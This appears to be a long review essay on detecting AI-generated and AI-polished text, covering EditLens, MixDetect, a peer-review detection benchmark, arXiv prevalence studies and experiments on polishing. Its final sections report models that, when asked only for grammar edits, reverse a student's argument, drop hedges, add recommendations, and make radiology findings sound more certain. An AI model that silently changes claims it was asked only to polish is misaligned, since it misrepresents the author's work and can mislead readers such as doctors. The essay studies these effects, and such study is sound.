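*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest yes-or-no detectors, which need no training. A language model computes how probable each word in the text is, given the words before it. The detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities and labels the text as AI-written if the average is above a threshold. This works because models mostly choose probable words, while people more often use words that a model would hardly ever pick.

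If a model changes the councillor's description of the library closure from "daft" to "ill-considered", her letter has one fewer improbable word. A thorough polish might remove dozens. The letter may then score between typical human text and typical model text, but under the threshold it is still classed as one or the other. Some detectors instead measure how sharply the probabilities fluctuate from word to word. Luo and colleagues found that short fragments and scattered edits weaken that signal too.

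Trained detectors also had trouble grading the degree of AI involvement. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier version of Pangram on texts that models had polished to four different degrees, and nearly all of Pangram's scores were close to 0 or 1. Some detectors add a third label, "mixed", but it covers everything from light corrections to a complete rewrite.

### Distance from the human draft

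When a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, a detector can look for the boundary between them. But when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, both contribute to every sentence, so there is no boundary to find. Thai and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram's maker, built EditLens to estimate how much a model has changed a human draft in such cases.

They started with human texts from before the release of ChatGPT and had three language models edit them according to a list of 303 instructions. With both versions in hand, they could measure the distance between them. To do so, they used embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine distance *d* between two embeddings is 0 if they point the same way, and it grows as they diverge. A simple rule turns this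 distance into a score:

- if *d* is 0.03 or less, the score is 0
- if *d* is 0.15 or more, the score is 1
- in between, the score is (*d* − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

If a model smooths the councillor's letter and the new version is at a distance of 0.06 from her draft, the score is 0.03/0.12, or 0.25. If she then asks for more detail and the distance grows to 0.12, the score rises to 0.75.

Thai and colleagues chose the lower limit by inspecting edits that seemed too small to affect authorship, such as a corrected typo. For the upper limit, they had models write a new text on the same subject as each human text, then looked for the distance that best separated these new texts from the heaviest edits. A score of 1 therefore means the text is about as far from the draft as a new text would be.

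In practice, EditLens receives only the finished text, without the draft, and predicts the score from that. Its best prediction is an average over all the drafts that might have led to that text. Suppose a letter is equally likely to be a good draft with light edits, which would score 0.1, or a rough draft that a model rewrote, which would score 0.7. The best prediction is 0.4, which is wrong in both cases. A fluent writer and a struggling one could get the same score after very different amounts of help.

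EditLens sorted test texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero, a commercial competitor, and 73.0% for the earlier Pangram. The distances roughly match human perception. Three people with long exposure to AI writing compared pairs of edited texts and picked the one with more AI editing. When Thai and colleagues treated the distance as a fourth judge, agreement among the four was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

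But "editing" in this research covers much more than polishing. Some of the 303 instructions ask for grammar corrections, while others ask for content, such as added research findings, facts that support the writer's claims or fixes to the problems with an argument. Conversely, when Thai and colleagues tried the default commands in Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, "Summarize this" was among the commands with the highest scores, although a summary need not add any ideas to the writer's own. The score reflects how much a text has changed, whether or not the writer delegated any judgment.

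### Which words changed

A single score also doesn't show where the changes are. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) presents a detector that works word by word. The researchers aligned the edited texts from the EditLens collection with their human sources and labelled each word as kept, substituted or inserted. A kept word scores 0, an inserted word scores 1, and a substituted word scores higher the further its meaning in context is from that of the word it replaced. From these examples, MixDetect learned to predict whether a model changed each word in a finished text, and how much.

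Averaging the predictions gives the scope of the editing (the share of words affected) and its intensity (how heavily the model changed those words). Their product is the overall magnitude:

magnitude = scope × intensity

If a model lightly adjusts 60% of the words in the councillor's letter, with an intensity of 0.2, the magnitude is 0.12. It is also 0.12 if the model rewrites 15% of the words with an intensity of 0.8. But that 15% could be the paragraph that gives her reason for opposing the closure, so it would be useful to know which words the model changed.

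MixDetect is fairly good at finding edited words. Its AUROC is 0.885, meaning it scores a randomly chosen edited word higher than a randomly chosen untouched one 88.5% of the time (guessing would give 50%). It is worse at estimating how heavy a substitution was, with a correlation of only 0.384 between its predictions and the true values.

It also distinguishes human revision from AI editing. When people revised their own essays, the average magnitude was 0.011, while AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594. In all 86 sets of essays, the AI-edited version scored higher than both human drafts.

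The method has two gaps as a measure of delegated judgment, though. MixDetect can only mark words that remain in the finished text, so it misses the change when a model cuts "in some cases" from a claim. Its training also gives an inserted "very" the same weight as an inserted "not", even though "not" reverses the claim.

EditLens and MixDetect put editing and generation on one scale, with generation at the top. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that this is too simple. They measured 14 stylistic features in about 45,000 human and generated texts and in 273,420 model-edited texts. Generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text and uses words more evenly. Editing increased variety only slightly and made word use less even. Its clearest effect was on lexical density, the share of words that carry content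 rather than grammar, but this feature hardly matters for recognizing generated text.

Word-frequency estimates don't distinguish a translated draft from a generated one, but in these experiments simple style features separated edited from generated text well. They were much worse at separating edited from human text. Neural networks trained to detect editing did better at that task, and combining the two approaches worked better than either alone.

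### Scoring content apart from wording

Bao, Rong and colleagues paired their grid of content and expression with a detector that scores a text separately on each. To isolate the content, they had GPT-4o rewrite the text simply and concisely while preserving its meaning. In their example, a short story in which Jane spots a puppy wandering in a park, reads its collar tag and returns it to a grateful owner becomes one plain sentence with the same events.

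They then ran Fast-DetectGPT, an existing detector based on word probabilities, on both versions. The simplified text gives the content score, the original gives the expression score, and a small classifier combines the two. The method assumes that ideas stay about as unusual or predictable as they were after a model has simplified the style. They also tried to isolate expression by having the model replace the subject matter and keep the style, but using the original text worked better.

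The relevant test separated texts with AI content, whether or not the wording seemed human, from texts with human content, including those a model had polished. On English texts, Fast-DetectGPT alone had an AUROC of 0.711, the content score alone had 0.798, and the two together had 0.855. The paper's abstract gives 0.705 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.849 for the combination, which is the same gain of 0.144.

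With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the texts with human content, the combined method finds 59% of those with AI content, compared with 47% before. This improvement shows that some trace of where the content came from can survive in a text, but it is not enough to judge an individual author. The test was also easier than real life, because the models worked from a title or a short prompt and so chose almost all the content. A human-written report on a routine experiment presumably has predictable content as well.

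*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) similarly separates a text's creator from its editor. Its detector uses the logical relations between parts of the text as evidence about the creator, and the style of small units within sentences as evidence about the editor.

*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (November 2026) sorts text into four classes instead of scoring it. Human-written text involves no model. With low AI involvement, the model makes surface edits to each sentence. With high involvement, it may reorganize and re-express a human draft but keeps the facts. In the fully AI class, the model receives only a topic or direction and supplies the rest. The paper bases these labels on the instructions the model received, not the resulting text, because it treats the degree of involvement as a property of the writing process that a detector's output doesn't directly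 reveal.

### A test on peer reviews

The most informative test of these distinctions is a benchmark of peer reviews. Several scientific conferences allow reviewers to polish their reviews with a language model but not to generate them. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) examined whether detectors can tell polished reviews from generated ones. They took 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers, all from 2017 or earlier, and had models produce reviews of the same papers with four levels of human input. The collection has 50,156 reviews, including 2,000 that they reworded with a tool for disguising AI text.

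They tested five detectors. LogLikelihood, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are free and rely on word probabilities. GPTZero and Pangram 3.0 (the commercial version of EditLens) label each review "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". The table gives the percentage of reviews each detector labelled "AI" in the harder part of the collection, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

| Origin of the review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | LogLikelihood | Binoculars |
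|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with the paper and reviewing guidelines | 97.0 | 96.0 | 72.1 | 46.0 | 21.6 |
| A model that also had general advice on reviewing | 99.3 | 95.8 | 68.2 | 40.9 | 22.3 |
| A model that expanded a person's key points | 92.6 | 89.4 | 63.1 | 30.5 | 14.1 |
| A person, with polishing by a model | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| A person alone | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

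Pangram labelled 98.3% of the fully generated reviews "AI" and only 3.1% of the polished ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 32, far higher than counting words typical of AI text can achieve. If one in four reviews with model involvement were fully generated and the rest polished, an "AI" label would raise the probability that a review was fully generated from 25% to 91%. Saha and colleagues still consider the policies unenforceable, because a 3.1% rate of false accusations is too high for a conference that punishes reviewers.

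The 3.1% applies to careful polishing. The models were not given the paper under review, most of the instructions told them explicitly to preserve the content, and Saha and colleagues discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. The figure also varied by model, from 0.5% for reviews that GPT-5 polished to 5.5% for those that Qwen-3 polished. When the researchers accepted every suggestion from Grammarly's proofreader on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled none of them "AI".

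With looser instructions, the models often added criticisms, and Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". In one pair of excerpts, the reviewer praises some results and asks questions about the method, while the "polished" version contains "Decision: Reject" and a request for more detailed experiments. An "AI" label would be harsh on a reviewer who asked only for better English, but it wouldn't be entirely wrong.

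Pangram and GPTZero wrongly label about the same number of polished reviews "AI", but their labels for the rest differ. Pangram labels 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human", while GPTZero labels only 10.5% that way. A survey that counted any sign of AI would therefore find it in about 25% of these reviews using Pangram and about 90% using GPTZero.

The error rate on polished text also affects how to read figures for whole papers. A review of about 350 words mostly fits into a single one of the windows in which Pangram reads text, while a paper fills many. Suppose an author has an entire paper polished, it fills 15 windows, and each has a 3.1% chance of a false "AI" label. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

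1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

If the errors always occur together, perhaps because the detector reacts to the author's style, the chance is still 3.1%. Nobody knows where the true figure falls between these extremes, and Saha and colleagues warn against applying their rate to whole papers. Even so, some of the 12.4% of biomedical papers in which She found at least one flagged passage may only have been heavily polished with AI.

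### When a model expands a person's points

In the benchmark's most ambiguous level, a reviewer decides what to criticize and a model elaborates. To simulate this, Saha and colleagues had a model reduce each human review to its key points, which averaged 163 words. A model then wrote a full review from those points, the paper and the guidelines. The full reviews averaged 679 words, so about three-quarters of the length was new. Pangram labelled 92.6% of them "AI" and 5.8% "Mixed".

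Suppose one of the reviewer's points is "baselines too weak", and the model expands it into a paragraph that names two missing comparisons and explains why they matter. The paragraph could be the same whether the reviewer already had those comparisons in mind or had only a vague impression that the experiments were insufficient.

None of the available labels fits such a review well. "AI" doesn't reflect that a person decided what was wrong with the paper, and "Polished" doesn't cover all the new supporting argument. Saha and colleagues think "Mixed" is best. That label is accurate, but it would also apply to a review in which a person wrote the summary and a model decided the verdict. In the four-class scheme, the review falls somewhere between high involvement, where the facts come from a person, and fully AI, where the person supplies only a brief idea.

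Pangram's "AI" label is almost useless for telling whether a reviewer delegated the judgment to a model or made it and had the model expand it. The label appears on 98.3% of reviews in the first case and 92.6% in the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. This is a reason for caution about Pangram's estimate that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated.

One could instead measure how much of the person's contribution survives in the text. In *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text*, Guo, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT randomly selected sentences from real abstracts and had it write a new abstract from each selection. They scored human involvement from 0 to 1 by how much of the prompt's meaning reappeared in the output. A detector trained on such texts could estimate the score without seeing the prompt, typically to within about 0.06.

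The expanded reviews would probably score high on this measure, since the model covered the reviewer's points. They would score low on the opposite measure, the share of the output that matches the prompt, because the model added most of the text. Both measures are legitimate, so someone who wanted to call the review human or AI could pick the one that supports that label. A high score on the first measure also doesn't show that the reviewer contributed much, since a single sentence that reappears intact can score as high as a page of notes.

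### What finished text can reveal

Two reviewers could ask the same model to review the same paper and receive identical text. The first might have spent a day on the paper, checked every criticism against it and agreed with them all, while the second submitted the review unread. A detector that works from the text alone must give both reviews the same score, however accurate it becomes, although only the first reviewer passes the control test.

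Careful checking sometimes affects detector scores, because people who read closely tend to make changes. When human experts edited AI-generated text, its EditLens score fell in 88.9% of cases. In a collection that professional writers had revised, MixDetect's magnitude fell in 96.8% of cases. But an author can also rework every sentence for style without questioning any of the claims, or check every claim, find nothing wrong and have no reason to change the text.

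A detector can indicate from a finished text that a model probably generated much of the wording and, with less confidence, that the content resembles what models produce from a short prompt. It can't determine whether the author considered the claims and endorsed them.

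## Are recent scientific papers edited or generated?

Two studies applied methods of this kind to papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, and reached opposite conclusions. *GPT Editors, Not Authors* (DeHaan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that almost all use of models in these papers is editing or translation. Huang and colleagues, who built the SnapJudge detector for mathematical writing, concluded in October 2026 that people now commonly use models for more than polishing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the methods can detect, and some from when the papers appeared.

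### Searching for a change of style

DeHaan and colleagues reasoned that if an author has a model edit a paper, the paper's style will be even throughout. If the author instead has the model generate one section and writes the rest by hand, the style should change abruptly where that section begins.

To find such changes, they scored every word by its log-odds:

log-odds = log[(*M* + 0.0001) / (*H* + 0.0001)]

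*M* is the sum of the word's frequencies across all the model texts, and *H* is the same sum for the human texts. The human texts were papers from 2021, and the model texts were versions of them that GPT-3.5 Turbo regenerated. If a word's frequencies add up to 0.3 in the model texts and 0.1 in the human ones, its log-odds are about 1.1. A positive score, such as 6.71 for "confidence", points to a model, and a negative score, such as −6.79 for "because", points to a person.

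They then computed a running total of the word scores through each paper. In evenly written text this total changes at a fairly steady rate, and it should start to climb faster where a generated paragraph begins. An algorithm called PELT finds the points that best divide such a sequence into segments, adding a division only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty. DeHaan and colleagues raised the penalty until no divisions remained. They used the penalty at which this happened, adjusted for how much the word scores vary within the paper, to measure how segmented the paper is.

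They validated the measure on 2021 papers held out of the training data. They inserted a new GPT-written paragraph into some of the papers; it was on average 19.4% as long as the human text. The average threshold was 0.447 for papers with an inserted paragraph, 0.392 for the untouched originals and 0.336 for fully regenerated versions. The differences are statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group. If the thresholds are roughly normally distributed, a paper with an inserted paragraph has a higher threshold than an untouched one only about 61% of the time.

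For their main sample, DeHaan and colleagues started with 8,000 papers from January 2023 to May 2025 and kept the 2,408 that had a clearly marked abstract, introduction, and conclusion or discussion. They analysed only those sections. A paper's total log-odds and its threshold had a correlation of −0.64, but both depended heavily on length. When they compared each paper with others of similar length, the correlation was −0.023, indistinguishable from zero. Papers with more model-like wording were no more segmented than the rest, so DeHaan and colleagues concluded that generating part of a paper is highly uncommon.

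This test could easily have missed a fair amount of partial generation. Suppose one paper in five contained a generated paragraph like those in the validation. The paragraph would raise the threshold by about 0.39 standard deviations. Since it makes up only a sixth of the text, suppose it raises the paper's total log-odds by a third of a standard deviation (an invented figure). The expected correlation is the share of papers with such a paragraph, times the share without, times the two effects:

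0.2 × 0.8 × 0.39 × 0.33 ≈ 0.02

In a sample of 2,408 papers, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02.

A more basic problem is that complete generation also produces an even style. DeHaan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a fully generated paper from an edited one. Their title and their conclusion that researchers have used models responsibly therefore rest on the assumption that complete generation is rare, which they didn't test.

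An even style also fits several cases between editing and generation. An author could have a model write the abstract, introduction and conclusion and write the methods and results herself, and the three sections in the study would match. Or she could generate the introduction and then have the model polish the whole paper, which would even out the style. Editing can also be uneven. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, note that real documents tend to alternate between passages that only people wrote and passages that a model improved.

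DeHaan and colleagues also found that when one section of a paper has model-like wording, the others tend to have it too, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.62. But they don't report these correlations for papers from 2021, and sections on the same subject share vocabulary whether a person or a model writes them. Their list of strongly model-associated words includes "overflow" and "synchronization", which look more like topic words from particular papers than signs of a model's writing.

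### A detector with a class for polished text

Huang and colleagues trained detectors to sort passages into human-written, AI-polished and AI-generated. The human passages came from papers that predate ChatGPT. To make generated passages, they deleted a passage from a paper and had a model write a replacement, given the rest of the paper. To make polished ones, they had a model rewrite a human passage once, prompting it to improve fluency and clarity without changing the meaning.

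For each window of text, the detector produces three scores: *h* for human-written, *g* for generated and *p* for polished. It then applies two rules:

- if log(eᵍ + eᵖ) − *h* is below a threshold τ, the window is human-written
- otherwise, the window is generated if *g* − *p* is at least γ, and polished if not

The logarithm is close to the larger of *g* and *p*. For example, with invented values of 1 for *h*, 6 for *g* and 14 for *p*, the first quantity is about 13 and the second is −8. If τ is 10 and γ is 0, the window counts as polished. Huang and colleagues set τ so that only 0.005% of human windows would count as non-human, and γ so that at most 0.1% of polished passages would count as generated. Doubtful windows are therefore labelled human, or polished if the doubt is only between polished and generated.

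The table shows how the detector classified test passages when it read their LaTeX source, the code in which authors typeset mathematical papers.

| True origin | Judged human | Judged polished | Judged generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prose or proofs | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Polished prose | 18.9% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| Polished proofs | 44.1% | 55.6% | 0.4% |
| Generated prose | 18.2% | 0.2% | 81.5% |
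| Generated proofs | 21.3% | 0.0% | 78.6% |

Huang and colleagues then ran this detector on 811,456 windows from arXiv papers, and a version that reads plain text on another 363,147. They expected to find a lot of polishing, but the detectors classified at most 1.1% of windows as polished in any month, and up to 31.1% as generated. Huang and colleagues infer that common use today "goes beyond merely polishing the text".

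The trend over time comes from a separate detector that classifies text only as human or generated. It flagged as generated just 0.003% of prose passages and 0.008% of proofs from before ChatGPT.

| Month | Mathematics prose | Mathematics proofs | Computer science prose | Computer science proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| December 2024 | 2.6% | 0.3% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
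| December 2025 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 35.0% | 30.3% |
| August 2026 | 23.1% | 17.6% | 40.8% | 39.8% |

These dates resolve part of the conflict. DeHaan and colleagues' sample ended in May 2025, and most of it comes from months when the detector flagged less than a tenth of passages, even in computer science. Editing could have been the main use of AI in 2023 and 2024, and generation could have overtaken it since.

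The monthly shares measure generation only approximately. The two-class detectors have no class for polished text, so they label some of it as generated. At a strict threshold, they flagged between 17% and 42% of the polished peer reviews in the harder part of the benchmark by Saha and colleagues. They also miss much of the text from the newest models. The LaTeX version caught less than half of the passages that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 generated. The flagged share of computer science prose has fallen since May 2026, when it was 47.6%, but this may only be because authors have moved to models the detector wasn't trained on.

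### Why so little polishing turned up

The detectors misclassify many polished passages as human, so some polishing goes uncounted. Older tools are worse at this. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) tested four detection methods on abstracts that models had polished, and on average the methods classified 86% as human. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), detectors also failed on texts that were partly human and partly generated, though they did well on purely human and purely generated ones.

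Missed passages can't explain the result for the kind of polishing that Huang and colleagues trained on. Their detector did worst on proofs in plain text, where it recognized 32.3% of the polished passages. Even if that rate applied to every window, a count of 1.1% would imply a true share of 3.4%, far below 31.1%.

Lighter polishing could be much more common. On APT-Eval, a public collection of texts with different degrees of polishing, the two-class detector for plain text flagged 44% of the most heavily polished texts but only 3% of the most lightly polished. If the three-class detector is about equally insensitive, it would have detected polishing in only 0.9% of all windows even if authors had had 30% of them lightly polished. A low count of polished windows is therefore very weak evidence of how many authors have a model fix their grammar.

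It doesn't explain the windows that the detectors classified as generated, though. Those could be the result of editing only if the detectors misclassify some kind of editing as generation. One might suspect that they learned to recognize a single prompt. Miletić and Falk asked colleagues and students which prompts they use to improve their writing and collected ten, some as loose as "Improve the following". That instruction gives a model more freedom than an instruction to keep the meaning unchanged.

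But the detectors also worked on polished texts that other teams had made with other prompts. The median of *g* − *p* among texts that the plain-text version classified as non-human was between −10 and −11.4 in each of these collections, clearly on the polished side. For arXiv windows from 2025 and 2026, the same median was +13. Given this gap, a single round of ordinary polishing is unlikely to account for most of the windows classified as generated.

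Huang and colleagues tested neither translation nor repeated revision. A detector may well classify a translation as generated text. Someone who asks for a clearer paragraph, then a shorter one, then a more confident one may have very little of her draft left, although she only asked for an edit each time.

Authors' disclosures give some evidence of how often they use AI for translation. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, collected the disclosures of AI use in 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that encouraged authors to include one. About 64% of the submissions did, a far higher share than in journals. Of these disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing and 1.6% mentioned translation.

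If the disclosure statements are accurate, translation is too rare to explain why detectors flag around 40% of computer science prose. Accurate statements would also be good evidence that the papers were edited rather than generated, but they are probably not very accurate. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement word for word in 95 submissions. It credits the model only with improving the language, but Pangram classifies the statement itself as AI-generated. Authors also have a reason to write "polishing" when they mean translation, since disclosing translation can reveal to reviewers that English isn't their first language, as Mohapatra and Pruthi point out.

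### Generated wording and human results

A passage that the detector correctly flags as generated can still contain a person's ideas. In one test, Huang and colleagues had a model list every logical step of a human-written passage and then write a new passage from the list. The two-class detectors flagged between 89% and 96% of the new passages, although the ideas all came from a person.

In another test, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 compare generated passages with the human originals they replaced. The detectors caught most of the generated passages that GPT-5.6 judged equivalent in content, and the detection rate was only a few points lower than for passages with different content. The researchers conclude that their detectors respond to how a passage is written rather than to its content.

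Suppose one mathematician works out the proof of a lemma on a blackboard and has Claude write it up from a photograph. Another gives Claude the lemma and asks for a proof. The detector will probably classify both proofs as generated, but only the second mathematician got the argument from the model. The second case is realistic now that models can settle research questions. In July 2026, a mathematician presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding open problem, and credited it to Claude Fable 5.

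A record of the prompts would help tell the two mathematicians apart, but a score computed from it may not. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, examined a method that measures human contribution by how well a person's prompt predicts the final text. The same articles scored an average of 85% or 15% human, depending only on which prompt was on record. They conclude that such scores can't reliably establish what a person contributed without evidence of what the person added and how the text was produced.

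Huang and colleagues' inference is therefore sound in a limited sense. Models now compose a large share of the sentences in new arXiv papers, at least in computer science, and rewording a finished English draft probably doesn't account for most of it. On the scale from correcting words to making decisions, many papers are at translation, expanding notes or beyond. But when a model translates a draft or writes up results, the findings are still the authors' own, so 31.1% of windows could be generated with very little judgment delegated.

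### Review papers and other papers

Comparing review papers with papers that report new experiments could help show whether models are editing text or supplying content. A review summarizes published work, which a model can do from its training data or from articles it is given. A paper with new experiments needs results that somebody has to produce. If authors mainly want help with their English, both kinds should contain about the same amount of model wording, but if they let models supply content, reviews should contain more.

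In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a flood of generated ones. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested that justification in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*. They used a language model to separate review and position papers from other papers, then ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the titles and abstracts.

| Computer science papers | Flagged in 2023 | Flagged in 2025 |
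|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 2.7% | 23.3% |

They also used Liang and colleagues' mixture estimate, which gave a smaller gap in 2025, 28.2% against 18.9%. They corrected these figures because the method had found model wording in 13.1% of reviews from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. By this estimate, about 3,400 reviews and 26,700 other papers in 2025 were AI-generated, so Elazar and Antoniak doubt that a ban on reviews will save arXiv's moderators much work.

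The higher rate in reviews is modest evidence that some authors let models supply content. Reviews and experimental papers come from different authors and subfields, and review authors may simply need more help with English. Pangram found no significant difference between the two kinds of paper in mathematics and statistics. The rate for other papers also rose almost ninefold in two years, and a model that only summarizes existing literature can't have supplied new experimental results.

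Elazar and Antoniak also ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it classified only 57.9% of them as generated. The figure was 50.8% for reviews and 59.2% for other papers, a difference that could easily be chance with only 65 reviews in the sample. If researchers were handing over whole reviews to AI much more often than other whole papers, the figure should be higher for reviews.

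The check is also relevant to the claim by DeHaan and colleagues that authors who use a model tend to use it throughout. In about two-fifths of these papers, Pangram flagged the abstract but not the paper as a whole. The rest of such a paper may contain some model wording too, but many authors apparently write most of the paper themselves and then have a model write the abstract. By then the paper already contains the findings, so they delegate little judgment beyond the choice of which findings to mention.

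## Does polishing change claims and certainty?

When authors do the research and have a model reword the paper, the claims stay theirs only if the rewording doesn't change them. If the model turns "may cause" into "causes", or a firm conclusion into a tentative one, it replaces a judgment the authors thought they had already made. Three experiments from 2026 test how often this happens, and their results seem at first to conflict.

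### Essays written with a model at hand

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 native English speakers in the United States write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model generate less than 40% of their text, according to their own estimates and a check of the chat transcripts. The other 27 used it heavily.

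GPT-4o then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

The result is weak evidence that the model caused the neutrality. Access to the model was random, but people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness, or no interest in the task, may be more likely both to let the model write the essay and to end up neutral. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure excludes the 28 lighter users.

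It is also hard to tell from the transcripts where a neutral position came from. One heavy user began by asking for ideas, and the model's list included the point that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. The user then requested an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but can't buy true happiness with it. The finished essay is neutral, and the user dictated its thesis, but the user may have already held that view or may have taken it from the list.

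Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the results as people who wrote unaided. They may therefore have seen little reason to revise their essays.

### Edits compared with the writers' own revisions

Most of those heavy users had the model generate text. To study editing, Abdulhai and colleagues used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, arguing for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the students then revised their own work. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with several different instructions. They could then compare each model's revision with the one the student made without a model. This comparison is close to an ideal version of the counterfactual test.

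The students made fairly small changes. The models changed much more, even when asked for minimal edits, Abdulhai and colleagues report. But the prompt they used was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites the model to replace every sentence. Their grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is closer to what most people mean by polishing, and it had a much smaller effect. The table shows how far each prompt moved the essays' embeddings when the models did not see the expert's comments.

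| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | 0.347 | 0.240 |

Adding expert comments to the grammar prompt roughly tripled its effect. The shift, measured with a different embedding model, rose from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. This is to be expected, since the experts commented on claims, evidence and reasoning as well as word choice. A model given both the comments and the grammar instruction had conflicting requests, and it partly followed the comments.

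Some grammar edits changed what the student had argued. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude's grammar edit changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason, so it no longer supports the conclusion. The edit also dropped "perhaps". Another student wrote that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" and kept that sentence when revising the essay. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit made them only "likely" to be a hindrance, limited the claim to the near term and added a recommendation to continue testing them.

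A copy editor who made these changes without asking would be overstepping, but these are selected examples. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed a student's conclusion, and support this with examples rather than a count. In another of their sample essays, the student is wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one, and GPT-5 mini's grammar edit keeps both points.

Embedding distance can't replace that count, because an embedding reflects a text's vocabulary, tone and level of detail as well as its claims. If a model turns a chatty anecdote into formal prose, the embedding can move a long way without any claim changing. That probably explains a good part of the shift here, because when the models made general revisions they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used many more adjectives. Swapping the perks and the cons reverses an argument but may hardly move the embedding,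 since both versions discuss the same points in similar words. A shift of 0.051 is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the distance between an essay and a version of it that argues the opposite.

The distances do at least indicate that, outside the grammar condition, the models replaced far more of each essay than its writer did in response to the same comments. A writer who wants to check the result therefore has far more changes to read.

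### How certain the text sounds

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied a narrower property that is easier to interpret. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, a rewrite changes it by

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their originals and 20 sound less certain, the distortion is 50% and increases are 1.5 times as common as decreases.

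Since nobody can measure c directly, Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare each rewrite with its original, both unlabeled, and rate on a five-point scale which sounded more certain. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts. If the two ratings favored different texts, they counted the pair as unchanged.

To validate this judge, they had 129 people rate 240 pairs of texts. The raters' agreement was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. It is therefore at least as good a judge as one human reader, but many of the changes it detects are ones some readers wouldn't notice.

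The main experiment used 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased a sentence or rewrote it for a new audience. The last two columns give the number of increases in certainty for each decrease.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
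|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. In one example, a radiologist listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and Qwen3's paraphrase presented it as the explanation. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist only suggested.

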